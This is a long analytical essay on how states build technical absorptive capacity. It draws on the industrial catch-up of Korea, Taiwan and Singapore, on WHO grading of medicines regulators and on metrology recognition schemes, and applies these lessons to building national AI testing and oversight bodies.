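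The result hardest to reconcile with the model comes from a country that was itself catching up. *Productivity Implications of R&D, Innovation, and Capital Accumulation for Incumbents and Entrants* (2022) measured how much firms gained from the knowledge of other firms nearby. Established firms that did R&D gained only from firms in their own industry, while established firms that did none gained from other industries as well. Read literally, the 1989 equation implies that firms without R&D gain nothing from other firms' knowledge.

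The study's explanation is that these firms must have built absorptive capacity in some other way. This is plausible, since Cohen and Levinthal themselves say that firms also acquire it through production experience and technical training. But if every firm that learns without doing research must already have had absorptive capacity, no evidence could refute the theory. Testing the explanation would require measuring the training or experience separately and showing that firms with more of it learned more.

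### Evidence from whole countries

In *A novel approach to national technological accumulation and absorptive capacity*, Criscuolo and Narula tried to build a national model of absorptive capacity up from the firm-level one, and proposed that national capacity has a nonlinear relationship with the technology gap. Khan objects that adding up firms leaves out courts, regulators, public finances and the electricity supply.

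Most country studies therefore start from national statistics. In 2008 Jan Fagerberg and Martin Srholec applied factor analysis, which groups indicators that tend to move together, to 25 indicators for 115 countries from 1992 to 2004. According to Khan, this produced four groups: the innovation system, the quality of governance, the type of political system and openness to the world economy. The first two appeared to matter most for development. A 2017 follow-up with 11 indicators and 114 countries again found that technology and governance were significant.

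Khan's own results differ on technology, as he found that spending on technology and R&D had no effect on growth. He studied 82 low- and middle-income economies between 2005 and 2019, most of them poor enough to qualify for concessional World Bank loans, and reduced 47 variables to 13 factors. Infrastructure, finance, public policy and specialised skills all went with faster growth. He advises finance ministries with tight budgets to put infrastructure first, especially electricity and communications.

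The two sets of findings may be compatible. Fagerberg and Srholec's sample covered countries at very different levels of development, so their technology measure may partly separate rich countries, such as Germany, from poor ones, such as Ghana. Many of the poorer economies in Khan's sample spend so little on R&D that there is little variation to study, and he had to estimate missing figures statistically. He also suggests that research funding achieves little where surrounding conditions are bad. His result gives a poor state reason to check that its researchers will have electricity, data and someone to use their findings, but it is weaker evidence that the state should do no research.

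*Why Do Some Countries Innovate Better than Others?* (2024) followed OECD countries over time and divided national absorptive capacity into potential capacity, roughly the ability to take in knowledge, and realised capacity, the ability to use it. Both open, participatory science policy and expert-led policy were associated with more innovation. Potential capacity strengthened the link for participatory policy and weakened it for expert-led policy, while realised capacity did the reverse. If this is right, a country can't expect more absorptive capacity to improve everything. The pattern is intricate enough that it should ideally be confirmed in other data before governments design institutions around it.

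Researchers also disagree about what to measure. Frenz and Ietto-Gillies (2024), in *Indicators of absorptive capacity*, found 741 articles with the term in their titles but no consensus on which indicators should represent it, since nobody can observe it directly. They combined measures such as R&D, patents, scientific papers, education and transport links for 25 European countries. Khan includes business regulation and social inclusion. Two studies of "national absorptive capacity" may therefore measure very different things.

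Cause and effect are just as hard to separate. Growth pays for laboratories, schools and power stations, so a country with more of them may be growing for some other reason. Following the same countries over time removes the effect of differences that never change, such as geography, but an export boom could still raise both growth and the research budget in the same year. None of these studies counts how often people in a country correctly understood and used a finding from abroad, which is what matters here. They measure growth or innovation instead, so their evidence of learning is indirect.

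Consistent evidence from psychology, spending patterns and industry data gives decent support to the broad claim that learners need prior knowledge. The claim that they get it by doing formal research is much less well supported, particularly for poorer countries.

### A state that only reads reports

In the 1989 model, a state that does no testing or research of its own and only reads other institutes' reports has an M of zero and therefore a γ of zero, so it learns nothing however much the institutes publish. This is too strong for any real government, since an official who reads that a particular version of an AI model leaks patients' records has learned something useful without testing anything.

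Cohen and Levinthal's list of conditions that make learning hard is a better guide to when reading is enough. A warning that identifies a product and the action to take is written for the user and needs little interpretation. A technical report on whether a new model can plan a cyberattack meets most of the conditions: the field moves quickly, the methods build on earlier methods, much of the skill in elicitation is never written down, and the report was written for someone else. The theory predicts that a state without testers will get little from the report, even though it is free. But the theory was built for firms and may not hold for public testing bodies.

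Overlooking a report may be a bigger problem than misreading it. Absorptive capacity includes recognising the value of new information, and an official who has never tried to draw out a model's full ability has no particular reason to notice that a new paper undermines last year's reassuring results. The ministry would then be in lockout, still believing that its arrangements were adequate. By the time an incident ended the lockout, the ministry would have several years of methods to catch up on.

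Sending one well-informed person to the International Network's meetings would help less than it seems, because the people who supervise hospitals and banks at home would need enough background to use what that person brought back. Without it, they would probably turn to whoever explains things in terms of their needs, often the company selling the product. In Cohen and Levinthal's data, firms needed less research of their own to use knowledge from suppliers than knowledge from universities. Supplier knowledge is easier to absorb partly because the supplier has already fitted it to the customer, but the supplier also has an interest in how the customer understands it.

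In this theory, a state can build absorptive capacity through practice and training, even if it makes no discoveries. It therefore makes sense for a small team to repeat a published evaluation on an open-weight model even if the result is already known. The repeat would add almost nothing to existing knowledge, but the team would learn how much the score changes with a different prompt or a few more attempts. It would then have some idea of where to look for problems in the next foreign report.

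## How did Korea, Taiwan and Singapore catch up?

Korean and Taiwanese engineers learned to make cars and microchips by starting with products that foreign companies already made and learning from whatever went wrong. An evaluation team might learn in much the same way by repeating a published test. Singapore invited foreign companies in and had them help train its workforce. Keun Lee (2024), in *Innovation–Development Detour in South Korea*, puts Korea's income per person at about 10 per cent of the American level in 1960, 20 per cent in 1980 and 70 per cent by the end of the 2010s. Economists still disagree about why it rose so fast, partly because the government was doing so many things at once.

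### Korea brings its scientists home

In the 1960s only about one in ten Korean scientists who studied abroad came back. Those who joined a state laboratory became civil servants, with poor pay and strict rules on spending. The government tried to free its existing institutes from these rules. According to Moon, in *The Creation of Government-supported Research Institutes during the Park Chung-hee Era*, the attempt failed because the staff did not want to lose their status as public officials.

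The solution was a new institute. In May 1965 the American president, Lyndon Johnson, offered to help Korea's president, Park Chung-hee, set one up. Moon interprets the offer partly as compensation for Korea's decision to send combat troops to Vietnam. The Korea Institute of Science and Technology (KIST) opened in February 1966 as an independent foundation with government funding. The Koreans wanted this structure to avoid the inefficiencies of their national institutes, and the Americans wanted it to limit interference by the Korean government.

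KIST paid its scientists three times what the national universities paid their professors. Of the first 25 scientists who returned from abroad to work there, 24 renewed their contracts. The institute was supposed to do contract research for industry, but companies initially saw little use for it. Some gave money for KIST to the president's office without asking for any particular research, so the payments looked more like political donations. Companies became more interested when KIST helped them solve problems with imported equipment or raw materials.

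Moon gives the Korean institutes of the 1970s more credit for the researchers they trained than for the research they produced. Many of those researchers later moved to universities and companies. By the 1980s, 68.4 per cent of Korean scientists who had studied abroad were returning. KIST doesn't account for all of these returns, since a fast-growing economy would have attracted some of the scientists anyway, but it employed the early returnees before companies were looking to hire them.

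### A telephone exchange and a mobile network

In the mid-1970s, Korean households waited two to three years for a telephone. A line that the owner could resell cost as much as an apartment. In 1976, ministers decided that Korea should develop its own digital exchange, the equipment that connects calls. The work went to what became the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), the state laboratory that now houses Korea's AI Safety Institute.

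ETRI's *Leap Forward for Future Information Communications* describes prototype telephone exchanges with 96, 200 and then 500 lines. The third went into a field trial in 1982. By then ETRI had about 30 specialists in electronic exchanges, and it asked the government for 24 billion won over five years, when a large factory cost about 5 billion. The plan also mentions 1,300 researchers, but ETRI's Korean-language version shows that this is a cumulative count, so the team was much smaller at any one time. The engineers used hundreds of cheap 8-bit processors, which let different groups build and test parts of the system at the same time. A model with 9,600 lines followed in 1984, and the exchange, named TDX, entered commercial service in March 1986. The wait for a telephone eventually fell to about a week.

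ETRI's next large project was a digital mobile network. It first planned to use a technology that European and North American companies were about to bring to market, which would have left Korea behind again. It switched to CDMA, a method that lets many calls share the same radio frequencies by giving each call its own code. The American company Qualcomm had built a test system, but nobody had yet run a commercial CDMA network. ETRI and Qualcomm signed a joint development plan on 6 May 1991.

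The communications ministry then brought the deadline forward by two years, to 1995, while another ministry was still arguing for the older technology. ETRI's *The Key Player that Opened the 1 Phone Per Person Era* recounts that its engineers worked out the detailed design from Qualcomm's general one rather than wait for Qualcomm's blueprints. They also connected the American test system to a later version of their telephone exchange. They made the first call in April 1994, and commercial service began in 1996. By the end of that year Koreans had bought a million mobile phones, most of them Korean-made.

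These are ETRI's own accounts of its successes, and they probably leave out many difficulties. But the claim that the first project prepared the way for the second is easy to believe, because the mobile prototype included the exchange. Newswise's *CDMA Commercialization Milestone Honored* (2024) also traces the mobile plan to experience with TDX.

### Hyundai's deliberate crises

Linsu Kim, who defined technological capability, described Korea's industrial history as a move from imitation to innovation. A company first learns to operate foreign technology, then to modify it, and finally to design its own. In *Crisis Construction and Organizational Learning*, Kim (1998) studied how Hyundai Motor did this. He divides absorptive capacity into what a company already knows and how hard it tries to learn. Hyundai added to its knowledge by bringing in people and technology from outside, and its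 managers increased effort by deliberately creating crises, setting goals that staff could not reach with their existing skills.

Hyundai began making cars in 1968 by assembling Ford Cortinas from kits. The factory took six months to build. According to Hagerty's *Hyundai’s First Car, the Pony, Turns 50*, Hyundai's builders and a team of Ford engineers lived on the site and worked sixteen-hour days.

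Hyundai drew on expertise from several countries to develop the Pony, its first own model. The Asia Business Daily's *Hyundai Pony Opens the 'My Car Era'* lists a 1973 contract with Italdesign for the body and another with Mitsubishi for engines, transmissions and rear axles. In 1974 Hyundai hired George Turnbull, a former executive of British Leyland. Because no single partner supplied everything, Hyundai's own engineers had to make the parts work together. In 1989, *The Design and Development of the Hyundai Alpha Engine* described the first new engines that the company produced in-house.

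Kim's explanation fits this history, but copying Hyundai's approach would be risky. Hyundai survived its crises, and business scholars are less likely to study a company that set itself an impossible deadline and went bankrupt. Kim's theory suggests that a crisis should come after some training, as it did with the Pony, because working harder helps people who know enough to learn from their mistakes.

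### Taiwan buys an old technology

In 1973 Taiwan's income per person was about $8,000 in today's terms, roughly the level of Nicaragua or Bangladesh now. Its electronics companies mostly assembled products for Western firms. Asterisk's *The Institute Behind Taiwan's Chip Dominance* describes how the economy minister, Sun Yun-suan, merged three laboratories that year into the Industrial Technology Research Institute (ITRI). It had 400 employees, ten of them with doctorates, and a budget of 210 million Taiwanese dollars, worth about US$16 million today. The National Academies' *Taiwan's Industrial Technology Research Institute* gives the budget as "$213 million", but that figure is almost certainly in Taiwanese dollars.

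Sun agreed to spend $10 million on a licence for chip technology from the American company RCA. ITRI had considered 14 suppliers, according to Robert Tsao, one of its trainees, in the Computer History Museum's *Taiwanese IT Pioneers* (2011). It chose RCA for its strength in CMOS, a kind of chip that uses little power. The two sides signed on 5 March 1976, Taiwan Today reports. RCA's 7.5-micron process was less advanced than those of the best American factories, which had reached 3 microns. But Business Next describes the older process as reliable and mature, and it was good enough for digital watches.

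The first 19 engineers left for the United States in April 1976, and more followed. Tsao remembers about 30 in all, while Business Next reports 35 to 40. One group studied chip design in New Jersey, and others studied manufacturing in Ohio, quality control in California and equipment in Florida. Tsao spent two months learning how RCA planned production and took its complete set of rules home.

Some of the hardest problems were bureaucratic. RCA would guarantee the plant's results only if ITRI bought the same machines RCA used, but Taiwanese law required open bidding for large purchases. Tsao went to the audit office every week to ask for an exemption. He finally got around the law through a state purchasing agency in New York, and was investigated for it for almost a year. The military also stopped the engineers from sending a design tape abroad because neither its officers nor the inspector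 it eventually assigned could understand the contents.

The demonstration plant opened in 1977. Within six months about 70 per cent of its chips worked, compared with 50 per cent in RCA's own factories. Tsao is less impressed by this than later writers, because the plant had new equipment and the initial target was low. He also thinks the team was unusually strong, since several members had doctorates from Princeton and were, if anything, overqualified for manufacturing.

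ITRI created its first company, United Microelectronics Corporation (UMC), in 1980. Asterisk reports that ITRI gave UMC the demonstration plant, but Tsao, who began running UMC in 1982, says ITRI kept the plant and competed with UMC for customers. Tsao was in a position to know, but he also has a reason to emphasise how little help UMC received. He complains that UMC's rival did much better.

The rival was Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), founded in 1987 to make chips that other companies design. Philips, the Dutch electronics company, contributed capital and more advanced technology. Tsao says TSMC also took over a second ITRI plant, which had taken $100 million and five years of work, along with 500 to 600 trained people, and paid about $2 million in rent. Asterisk credits the business model to Morris Chang, then head of ITRI. Tsao says he proposed it himself in 1984 and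 Chang advised the government against it.

ITRI's less famous achievement was to supply Taiwanese companies with experienced staff. It aimed for 15 per cent of its employees to leave each year, and most of those who left joined Taiwanese companies. By the late 1990s, about 40 per cent of managers in the neighbouring science park had worked at ITRI. The National Academies estimate that 13,000 people moved from ITRI into industry between 1973 and 2008. Some of the companies they joined later complained that ITRI was using public money to compete with them, and in 1993 the economy ministry cancelled ITRI's guaranteed annual budget.

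### Singapore uses foreign firms as teachers

Singapore had about two million people when it left Malaysia in 1965, and it lost access to a common market of 12 million. Britain was also about to close a military base that accounted for 16 per cent of the economy. *International Production and Industrial Transformation* (Athukorala and Ekanayake, 2024) explains that Prime Minister Lee Kuan Yew thought the country would starve if it waited for local traders to become industrialists, so it had to bring in companies that already knew how to manufacture.

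Singapore's Economic Development Board recruited foreign investors through a network of offices abroad. It offered them tax breaks and a single official they could call about any problem. Korea and Taiwan strictly regulated foreign investment and tried to build up local companies through licences and subcontracting. Singapore let foreigners own their factories outright and did not require them to transfer technology.

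Singapore's government asked some foreign companies to train people. Docomomo Singapore's *The "Teaching Factory" and Singapore's Industrial Revolution* describes training centres that the government ran with India's Tata, the German camera maker Rollei and Philips. According to Docomomo Singapore's *Memories of Rollei Singapore*, the Rollei centre was set up in 1973 and taught precision mechanics, optics and toolmaking. Rollei closed down in 1981, but the Swiss company Brown Boveri took over the centre and the training continued.

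The government then partnered with countries instead of companies, and by 1982 it had opened institutes with West Germany, France and Japan to train technicians. The German one started with 13 West German experts and 32 local staff. Manton (1996), in *The Singapore TVET System*, reports that the students worked a 44-hour week and, towards the end of their courses, made real products under contract for local industry. Nearly all the German assistance stopped in 1987, and the institute carried on without it. The various centres trained some 12,000 craftsmen and technicians over about two decades.

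Local companies gained much less from this strategy. Athukorala and Ekanayake write that the government sidelined local firms for about twenty years, partly because many Chinese business owners sympathised with the opposition. The government made a serious effort to connect local firms with the multinationals only after the 1985 recession. When Manton visited in 1996, most industrial jobs were still in foreign companies.

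### Train, do a real job, adapt, create

The successful projects went through similar steps, although not always in the same way.

| Project | Source of training | Early practical task | Adaptation | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyundai | Ford engineers on site, then advisers from several countries | Assembling Ford cars in a factory built in six months | The Pony, with Italian design and Japanese engine technology | Its own engines, described in 1989 |
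| ETRI's mobile network | Joint work with Qualcomm | A commercial system by 1995 | Qualcomm's test system joined to a Korean exchange | Commercial CDMA service in 1996 |
| ITRI | RCA's American plants | Working chips for watches | Higher yields than RCA's | UMC and TSMC |
| Singapore's institutes | Foreign instructors in Singapore | Contract work for local industry | Courses run without foreign help | A skilled workforce, mostly for foreign firms |

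The practical task probably mattered most, because it revealed problems that no licence or course could have covered. ITRI's engineers could have studied at RCA for years without learning that Taiwan's purchasing law would stop them from buying the machines. A task also let outsiders judge the learners by their results, such as whether a chip worked.

The evidence that tight deadlines help is weaker. ETRI finished its mobile network under severe time pressure, but the telephone exchange also succeeded, and it took ten years from the ministers' decision to commercial service. ITRI's national projects ran on four-year contracts, which gave researchers some pressure and some continuity.

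Training abroad was not essential either. Singapore's institutes reached many more people by bringing in 13 instructors than they would have by sending 13 students to Germany. ITRI's approach of sending engineers abroad made more sense when they needed to see a whole factory in operation.

### The state, the market or the choice of technology

Alice Amsden argued in *Asia's Next Giant* (1989) that Korea grew because its government deliberately interfered with prices. It gave selected companies cheap loans and protection from imports, but demanded results in return, above all exports. Amsden thought other interventionist governments lacked this discipline. Robert Wade made a related argument about Taiwan in *Governing the Market* (1990), emphasising officials who steered investment into particular industries and were independent enough to resist political pressure. The National Academies cite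 his finding that 11 of Taiwan's first 14 economy ministers had degrees in engineering or science.

Other economists, such as Bela Balassa and Anne Krueger, gave more credit to markets. They argued that these economies grew because they opened up to trade, kept prices and public finances under reasonable control, and stopped penalising exporters. Governments also subsidised favoured industries, but on this view growth might have been just as fast without the subsidies. Paul Krugman argued in 1994 that Singapore had grown mostly by putting more people to work, educating them better and buying more machines, with little improvement in how efficiently it used them.

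Markets alone don't easily explain ITRI. No Taiwanese company could have made advanced chips in the 1970s, and the state paid for the licence, the training and two plants. But the history doesn't show far-sighted planning either. Moon found that the science ministry and interested researchers led the creation of Korea's research institutes in the 1970s, rather than industry or the industrial ministries. The institutes became linked to Korea's drive for heavy industry partly because the two plans happened to coincide. If Tsao is right, Taiwan's government ignored the idea behind its most successful company for three years.

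Keun Lee thinks the debate over state versus market overlooks the choice of technology, which should matter to both sides. He uses patents to measure how quickly knowledge in a field becomes outdated. When new patents mostly cite recent ones, the field has a short cycle, and established companies' older knowledge is less useful, so a newcomer has less to catch up on. SASE's *Schumpeterian Analysis of Catch-up and Post-Catchup in Korean Capitalism* summarises his evidence that Korea and Taiwan moved towards short-cycle fields from the mid-1980s, while the leading rich countries specialised in longer-cycle ones. In telephone exchanges, for example, digital technology was replacing mechanical equipment, so decades of experience with the old machines were no longer much of an advantage.

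Korea had already doubled its income relative to the United States by 1980, before the shift that Lee measures, so the takeoff needs another explanation. This does not contradict Lee, who presents short cycles as a way for middle-income countries to keep growing. His theory does seem to conflict with Cohen and Levinthal's, in which a fast-moving field is harder to learn. Both could be right. Rapid change helps newcomers by making old knowledge less valuable, but countries that stop investing fall behind, so such a field might be easier to enter than to stay in.

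Lee's second claim is that catching up requires large, domestically owned exporters, because multinationals will leave when they find cheaper labour or bigger markets elsewhere. Singapore is an obvious problem for this claim, since Manton found very few big local companies there in 1996, when it was already rich. Singapore did lose companies such as Rollei, but it kept raising the skills of its workforce, which gave other companies a reason to come. Perhaps this could fill the factories of a city of a few million people but not those of a country the size of Korea.

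Korea, Taiwan and Singapore all intervened heavily in their economies, exported a great deal and invested in education, so comparing these three successes cannot settle the dispute over which of these factors mattered.

### Failures

Failures are more useful for this purpose. France launched the Plan Calcul in 1966 to build a company that could compete with IBM in advanced computers. Despite large subsidies, the companies it supported never reached a competitive size or led in technology. Asterisk blames the decision to go straight for the most advanced products without an electronics industry that could absorb the technology. The choice of products is a more convincing explanation than the lack of an industry, because France already had a substantial computer maker, Bull, before the plan began. ITRI chose an older process and a simple product, watch chips, which it could sell without having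 to beat IBM.

Korea and Taiwan also had failures, which are better comparisons because they shared a government, workforce and export markets with the successes. Korea's ministries rushed to copy KIST, especially around 1976. Moon says the new institutes adopted its management model without asking whether it suited their work. They didn't have the president's personal attention or American help, and several were in places where returning scientists did not want to live. Their operating money soon ran short. Korea set up separate shipbuilding and ocean research institutes in 1973, merged them in 1976 and split them again in 1978.

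After Park's assassination in 1979, the new government cut the number of institutes from 16 to 8. It merged KIST with a graduate school in 1981, and KIST regained its independence only in 1989. An institute that depends on one president's support is at risk when that president leaves power, even if it is formally independent.

Taiwan had less success with biotechnology, which the government made a priority in 1982 on the advice of the same group of foreign and overseas Chinese experts that had helped with semiconductors. Thirty years later, the National Academies doubted that the modest results justified the investment. Even a capable state with good advisers and a successful model to follow did not know which field would succeed. Taiwan's electronics companies had already been assembling products for foreign customers before ITRI was set up, and biotechnology may have had no comparable starting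 point.

### Advantages that are hard to copy

Exports gave governments and companies an outside test of whether they were learning. A minister could protect a weak company at home, but could not make Americans buy its products. Wealthy foreign buyers also told suppliers what was wrong with their goods. A country that sells mainly to its own government gets less of this information. Newcomers today are also less free to use Korea's methods, because World Trade Organization rules prohibit most countries from making subsidies conditional on exports.

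The Cold War helped too. The United States kept its market open to Korean and Taiwanese goods while both protected their own industries. By 1972, American food aid supplied about a quarter of the grain Koreans ate, according to Lee. Johnson's offer of a laboratory came with $150 million in development loans. RCA was willing to train the engineers of a future competitor, presumably because it did not expect them to become one.

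All three also had governments that faced little opposition. Singapore limited what unions could bargain for, and strikes had practically disappeared by the mid-1970s. Park ruled Korea as a dictator, and Taiwan's ruling party had a monopoly on power until 1990. Weak opposition made it easier to protect a favourite institute from critics, but it also protected Korea's hasty copies of KIST, since few people wanted to question the model of an institute the president had personally founded. Political control did not prevent economic trouble either. *Catching-up Crisis and Industrial Upgrading* argues that Korea's heavy reliance on credit left it exposed to financial markets, and that a model that had been excellent for catching up had reached its limits.

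Skilled people may be the hardest advantage to reproduce. Korea and Taiwan could recruit scientists and engineers who had already worked in American laboratories, many of whom wanted to help build up their countries. Taiwan also let university graduates do their military service at ITRI, and about 400 a year joined this way, each for at least four years. A country without conscription would have to compete for those graduates on pay, so KIST's salaries are a better guide to the cost than Taiwan's scheme.

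## Do lessons from industry carry over to testing and oversight?

Korean carmakers and Taiwanese chipmakers had customers who could quickly tell whether a product worked and go elsewhere if it did not. A government team that tests AI models has no such customer. If it wrongly reports that a model cannot help anyone break into a bank, it may never find out, because nobody tries the attack for a year or because investigators can't tell which model the attackers used. A false alarm is even harder to expose, because if banks pay for new defences and no attack follows, people will probably credit the defences.

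The ministry that pays for the team's reports is usually their main reader. Officials there can see whether a report arrives on time and whether it embarrasses anyone, but they may be unable to judge the quality of the work. A team that answers only to them could get worse for years without losing its budget.

The knowledge is also harder to buy. RCA sold Taiwan a whole manufacturing process, with training and a rule book. The nearest equivalent in AI would be a developer's internal test results and its staff's experience of how their safeguards fail. RCA earned licence fees by teaching others, but a developer that trained a foreign testing team would mainly get closer scrutiny in return. Outsiders can practise with open-weight models and published methods, but these don't replace what the developer's staff know about an unreleased model.

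ITRI could make watch chips with an old process, but a bank has to defend itself against criminals who use this year's models, so test results lose much of their value within months. The testing team's skills last longer, but a state should still expect to pay for testing every year rather than buy a single licence.

### How WHO grades medicines regulators

Medicines regulators are a closer comparison. The World Health Organization (WHO) points out that patients and health workers usually can't judge the quality of a medical product, so the public depends on a regulator to do it.

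WHO also grades the regulators. Its Global Benchmarking Tool has more than 260 indicators, according to The Herald's *Zim among six African countries to reach WHO Maturity Level 3*. They cover work such as approving products, inspecting factories, testing samples, overseeing clinical trials and tracking side effects. WHO places each regulator at one of four maturity levels. *Africa's Regulatory Transformation* (2026), an overview by the consultancy Sathguru, describes the levels roughly as follows.

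| Level | State of the regulatory system |
|---|---|
| 1 | Some elements exist |
| 2 | It performs the essential functions in part |
| 3 | It is stable, works well and fits together |
| 4 | It performs at an advanced level and keeps improving |

A regulator usually starts by assessing itself. WHO then leads a team of outside experts who check the evidence, and the regulator works through a development plan to close the gaps. HealthTimes reports that reassessment normally happens every three years.

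In 2017 no African regulator had reached level 3. Tanzania's became the first in December 2018 (WHO, *Tanzania is first African country to reach an important milestone*, 2018) and kept the level after a reassessment in 2023. Ghana's took six years to climb from level 1 to level 3. Zimbabwe's moved faster. According to Manyasi's *What China’s biotechnology rise means for Zimbabwe* (2026), it went from level 1 in 2021 to level 3 in May 2024, and in July 2026 it became the first in Africa and the fourth in the world to reach level 4. A month later Mozambique became the tenth African country to reach at least level 3 (allAfrica, *Mozambique Achieves Who Ml3 for 'Having Well-Functioning Regulatory System'*, 2026).

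Singapore, which has far more money, has gone further into specialised fields. In March 2026 it became the first country to reach level 4 for medical devices (WHO, 2026).

Zimbabwe is the more instructive case for a state outside the AI frontier. Its local manufacturers supply only about 20 per cent of the domestic medicines market, and its health service is short of doctors, nurses and laboratory scientists. It still built a medicines regulator that outside experts rate highly, though this took about five years and an assessor willing to tell it what was missing. A country can therefore build one good oversight body without first having a strong industry of its own or a generally well-staffed public sector.

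The levels describe how a regulator works, so a country at level 3 may still have fake tablets in its markets. They also apply only to particular fields. Mozambique's level covers medicines and imported vaccines, but not vaccines produced at home. A similar scheme for AI could recognise that a country audits welfare software well without implying that it can test a frontier model.

### Using another regulator's assessment

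Even a good regulator can't examine every product from scratch, which is why WHO encourages reliance. A regulator gives another's assessment "significant weight", as Sillo (2024) puts it in a presentation for WHO, but still takes the decision itself. For a new medicine, the process runs roughly like this:

1. A regulator with more resources, or WHO, examines the manufacturer's full file on quality, safety and effectiveness.
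2. The manufacturer applies to sell the product in a smaller country and lets that country's regulator see the confidential assessment. WHO (2018) leaves this choice to the manufacturer.
3. The smaller regulator confirms that it is dealing with the same product, considers whether anything about local patients or storage conditions changes the picture, and decides.
4. Once the product is on sale, the smaller regulator watches for side effects and bad batches.

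Relying on another body's assessment of a product can be quick. Forty-one authorities have joined WHO's scheme for diagnostic tests, and WHO reports that registration took an average of 71 days for the 38 products registered through it. Rich countries use reliance too. IMDRF (2026), a forum of medical device regulators, recommends it because products are becoming more complex while regulators' resources are increasingly stretched.

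WHO's *Good reliance practices in the regulation of medical products* (2021) advises regulators to use others' work wherever possible and to focus their own effort on work that nobody abroad can do for them, such as monitoring harms and checking goods on the local market. The same division of labour would suit AI testing and oversight.

A regulator also needs to know whose assessments deserve this weight. Regulators at levels 3 and 4 can apply for a place on a WHO list, but WHO first evaluates their actual performance, according to allAfrica. In July 2026 WHO named the first 12 device regulators eligible for transitional status on such a list (Eglovitch, 2026, *WHO announces first global list of medical device regulators*). AI evaluators have no comparable list, and the World Internet Conference graded countries on public documents alone.

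The deeper difference is the manufacturer's motive to disclose. A drug company shares its confidential assessment because it usually can't sell the product until the regulator registers it. Most states don't require such approval for AI models, so a developer already selling its product in Ghana gains little by sending the Ghanaian government its test file. A registered tablet should also have the same composition next year, whereas a developer can change a model on its own servers without the customer noticing. Reliance in AI therefore needs what medicines law already provides, a duty or a commercial reason to disclose what was tested and what has changed since. A government could create a modest version of this by refusing to buy an AI product unless the supplier discloses both.

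### How small laboratories earn trust abroad

National measurement institutes have found a way to show one another that their work is sound. Each maintains its country's reference standards for quantities such as mass, voltage and temperature, and certifies the instruments that local laboratories and factories use. If a Kenyan exporter weighs its goods on a locally certified scale, a German buyer has to decide whether to trust the certificate.

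National institutes from 38 states and two international organisations signed a mutual recognition arrangement in 1999, according to AIST's *CIPM Mutual Recognition Arrangement*. By January 2021 it covered institutes from 63 member states and 39 associate states and economies, along with four international organisations. Members accept one another's certificates only for measurements that the issuing institute has shown it can make.

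They show this through comparison exercises. In a simple one, a laboratory sends the same object, say a 100-gram weight, to each participant in turn. Every participant reports a value and an uncertainty, which is the margin within which it expects the true value to lie. The organisers then calculate a reference value, usually from the participants' own results. A common check is whether

|x − r| ≤ √(U² + V²)

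where x is the laboratory's value, U is its stated uncertainty, r is the reference value and V is the uncertainty of that reference. This simple form treats the two errors as independent.

Suppose the reference value is 0.10 milligrams above 100 grams, with an uncertainty of 0.10.

| Laboratory | Reported excess over 100 g | Stated uncertainty | Gap from reference | Largest acceptable gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
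| A | 0.50 mg | 0.60 mg | 0.40 mg | 0.61 mg |
| B | 0.40 mg | 0.10 mg | 0.30 mg | 0.14 mg |

Laboratory A passes with cheaper equipment because it was honest about its limits, while Laboratory B fails, despite coming closer to the reference value, because it claimed more precision than it had. A small state can therefore get modest measurements accepted without matching the best laboratories.

Besides taking part in comparisons, institutes provide evidence by running quality systems and submitting their claimed capabilities to peer review, according to *The CIPM MRA database (KCDB)* from the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM). BIPM publishes the approved capabilities and the comparison results in a free database, where the German buyer can look them up. By 2016 the database held almost 1,400 comparisons and more than 24,000 capabilities, according to CIPM's *Recommendations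 from the Working Group on the Implementation and Operation* (2016).

AI institutes have begun to run tests together, but they can't simply copy this method. If ten laboratories weigh the same object and one gets a very different answer, it has probably made a mistake. But a team that gets a much higher score than nine others when testing a model's ability to write attack code may just be better at eliciting the model's abilities. Judging the teams against a reference value based on their average would penalise the team that found the most.

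One remedy would be for the organisers to train a few hidden flaws into an open-weight model and give every team a copy. Knowing the flaws, the organisers could count how many each team found and how many it reported that weren't there. A team from a small state could earn a reputation this way without access to any developer's secrets. The exercise would be a weaker test of whether a team could find a dangerous ability that nobody had expected.

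### Agencies that only look right

Without outside checks like these, a public body can have the right name, law and organisation chart and still do very little. Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews call this isomorphic mimicry in *Looking Like a State* (2012). An organisation can justify its existence by what it achieves or by its resemblance to organisations that work elsewhere. If donors and ministers reward the resemblance, its managers have little reason to attempt the harder task of achieving results.

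Mozambique's budget reforms are one example. After the civil war, the government rewrote its financial laws and installed a modern information system. Its public finances scored better on a scale that aid donors use than those of every other African country except South Africa and Mauritius. But its marks averaged a B for changes in form, such as new laws, and a C for what officials did in practice. Budget documents were exemplary, while information about how the money was spent was poor. Ministry officials complained that the new system required management skills they did not have, and that nobody had asked them what kind of system they needed.

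Their complaint also illustrates what Pritchett and colleagues call premature load bearing, giving a young organisation tasks too complex for it to handle. An AI safety institute with five staff would be vulnerable to this. Ministers might want it to test new models, draft standards, audit welfare software and represent the country abroad, all in its first year. The staff could produce a document on each subject but would have no time to become good at any of these tasks.

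Pritchett and colleagues think a country should adopt an effective vaccine as it is, because it works everywhere. Copying fails where the work requires many separate judgements about particular people and cases, as in schools and courts. AI safety capacity includes both kinds of work. A state can copy evaluation software, but a procedure for handling a hospital's report of a faulty system has to suit the hospitals and officials who will use it.

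One option is aid that pays only after a third party has verified a result. In AI, a donor might pay for each audit that led a ministry to correct its system, rather than for training sessions. This would reduce the financial reward for institutions that only look capable, although it could also tempt auditors to pick the easiest systems.

They estimate that the 15 weakest states, at their past pace, would take 672 years to reach Singapore's level of administrative capability. Zimbabwe and Mozambique are both on their list of the 30 countries with the worst bureaucracies, and neither had improved since 1985. Yet both now have medicines regulators at level 3 or above. The grades could partly reflect mimicry, since Mozambique's budget system also impressed outside assessors. But Zimbabwe's regulator has now passed repeated assessments, and the average for a whole civil service is a poor guide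 to what one agency can achieve.

### Small agencies in Finland and Israel

A new agency might do better if few people notice it. Breznitz and Ornston (2013) argue in *The Revolutionary Power of Peripheral Agencies* that the boldest new policies behind high-tech growth in Finland and Israel came from agencies with little money or prestige. By contrast, many scholars credit a powerful central ministry for the industrialisation of Japan and Korea.

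Finland founded Sitra in 1968 under its central bank. *Mission critical* (Breznitz, Ornston and Samford, 2018) puts its endowment at €145 million, so small that the bank and other officials largely ignored it. Big companies preferred to deal with more powerful bodies, so Sitra worked with electronics firms that most industrialists looked down on. It pioneered research grants in the 1970s. When a larger agency, Tekes, took over that work in the 1980s, Sitra turned to venture capital. High-tech goods grew from 3.3 per cent of Finland's exports in 1980 to 26.8 per cent by 2000, according to *Innovative Economic Growth Policy* (Breznitz, 2026).

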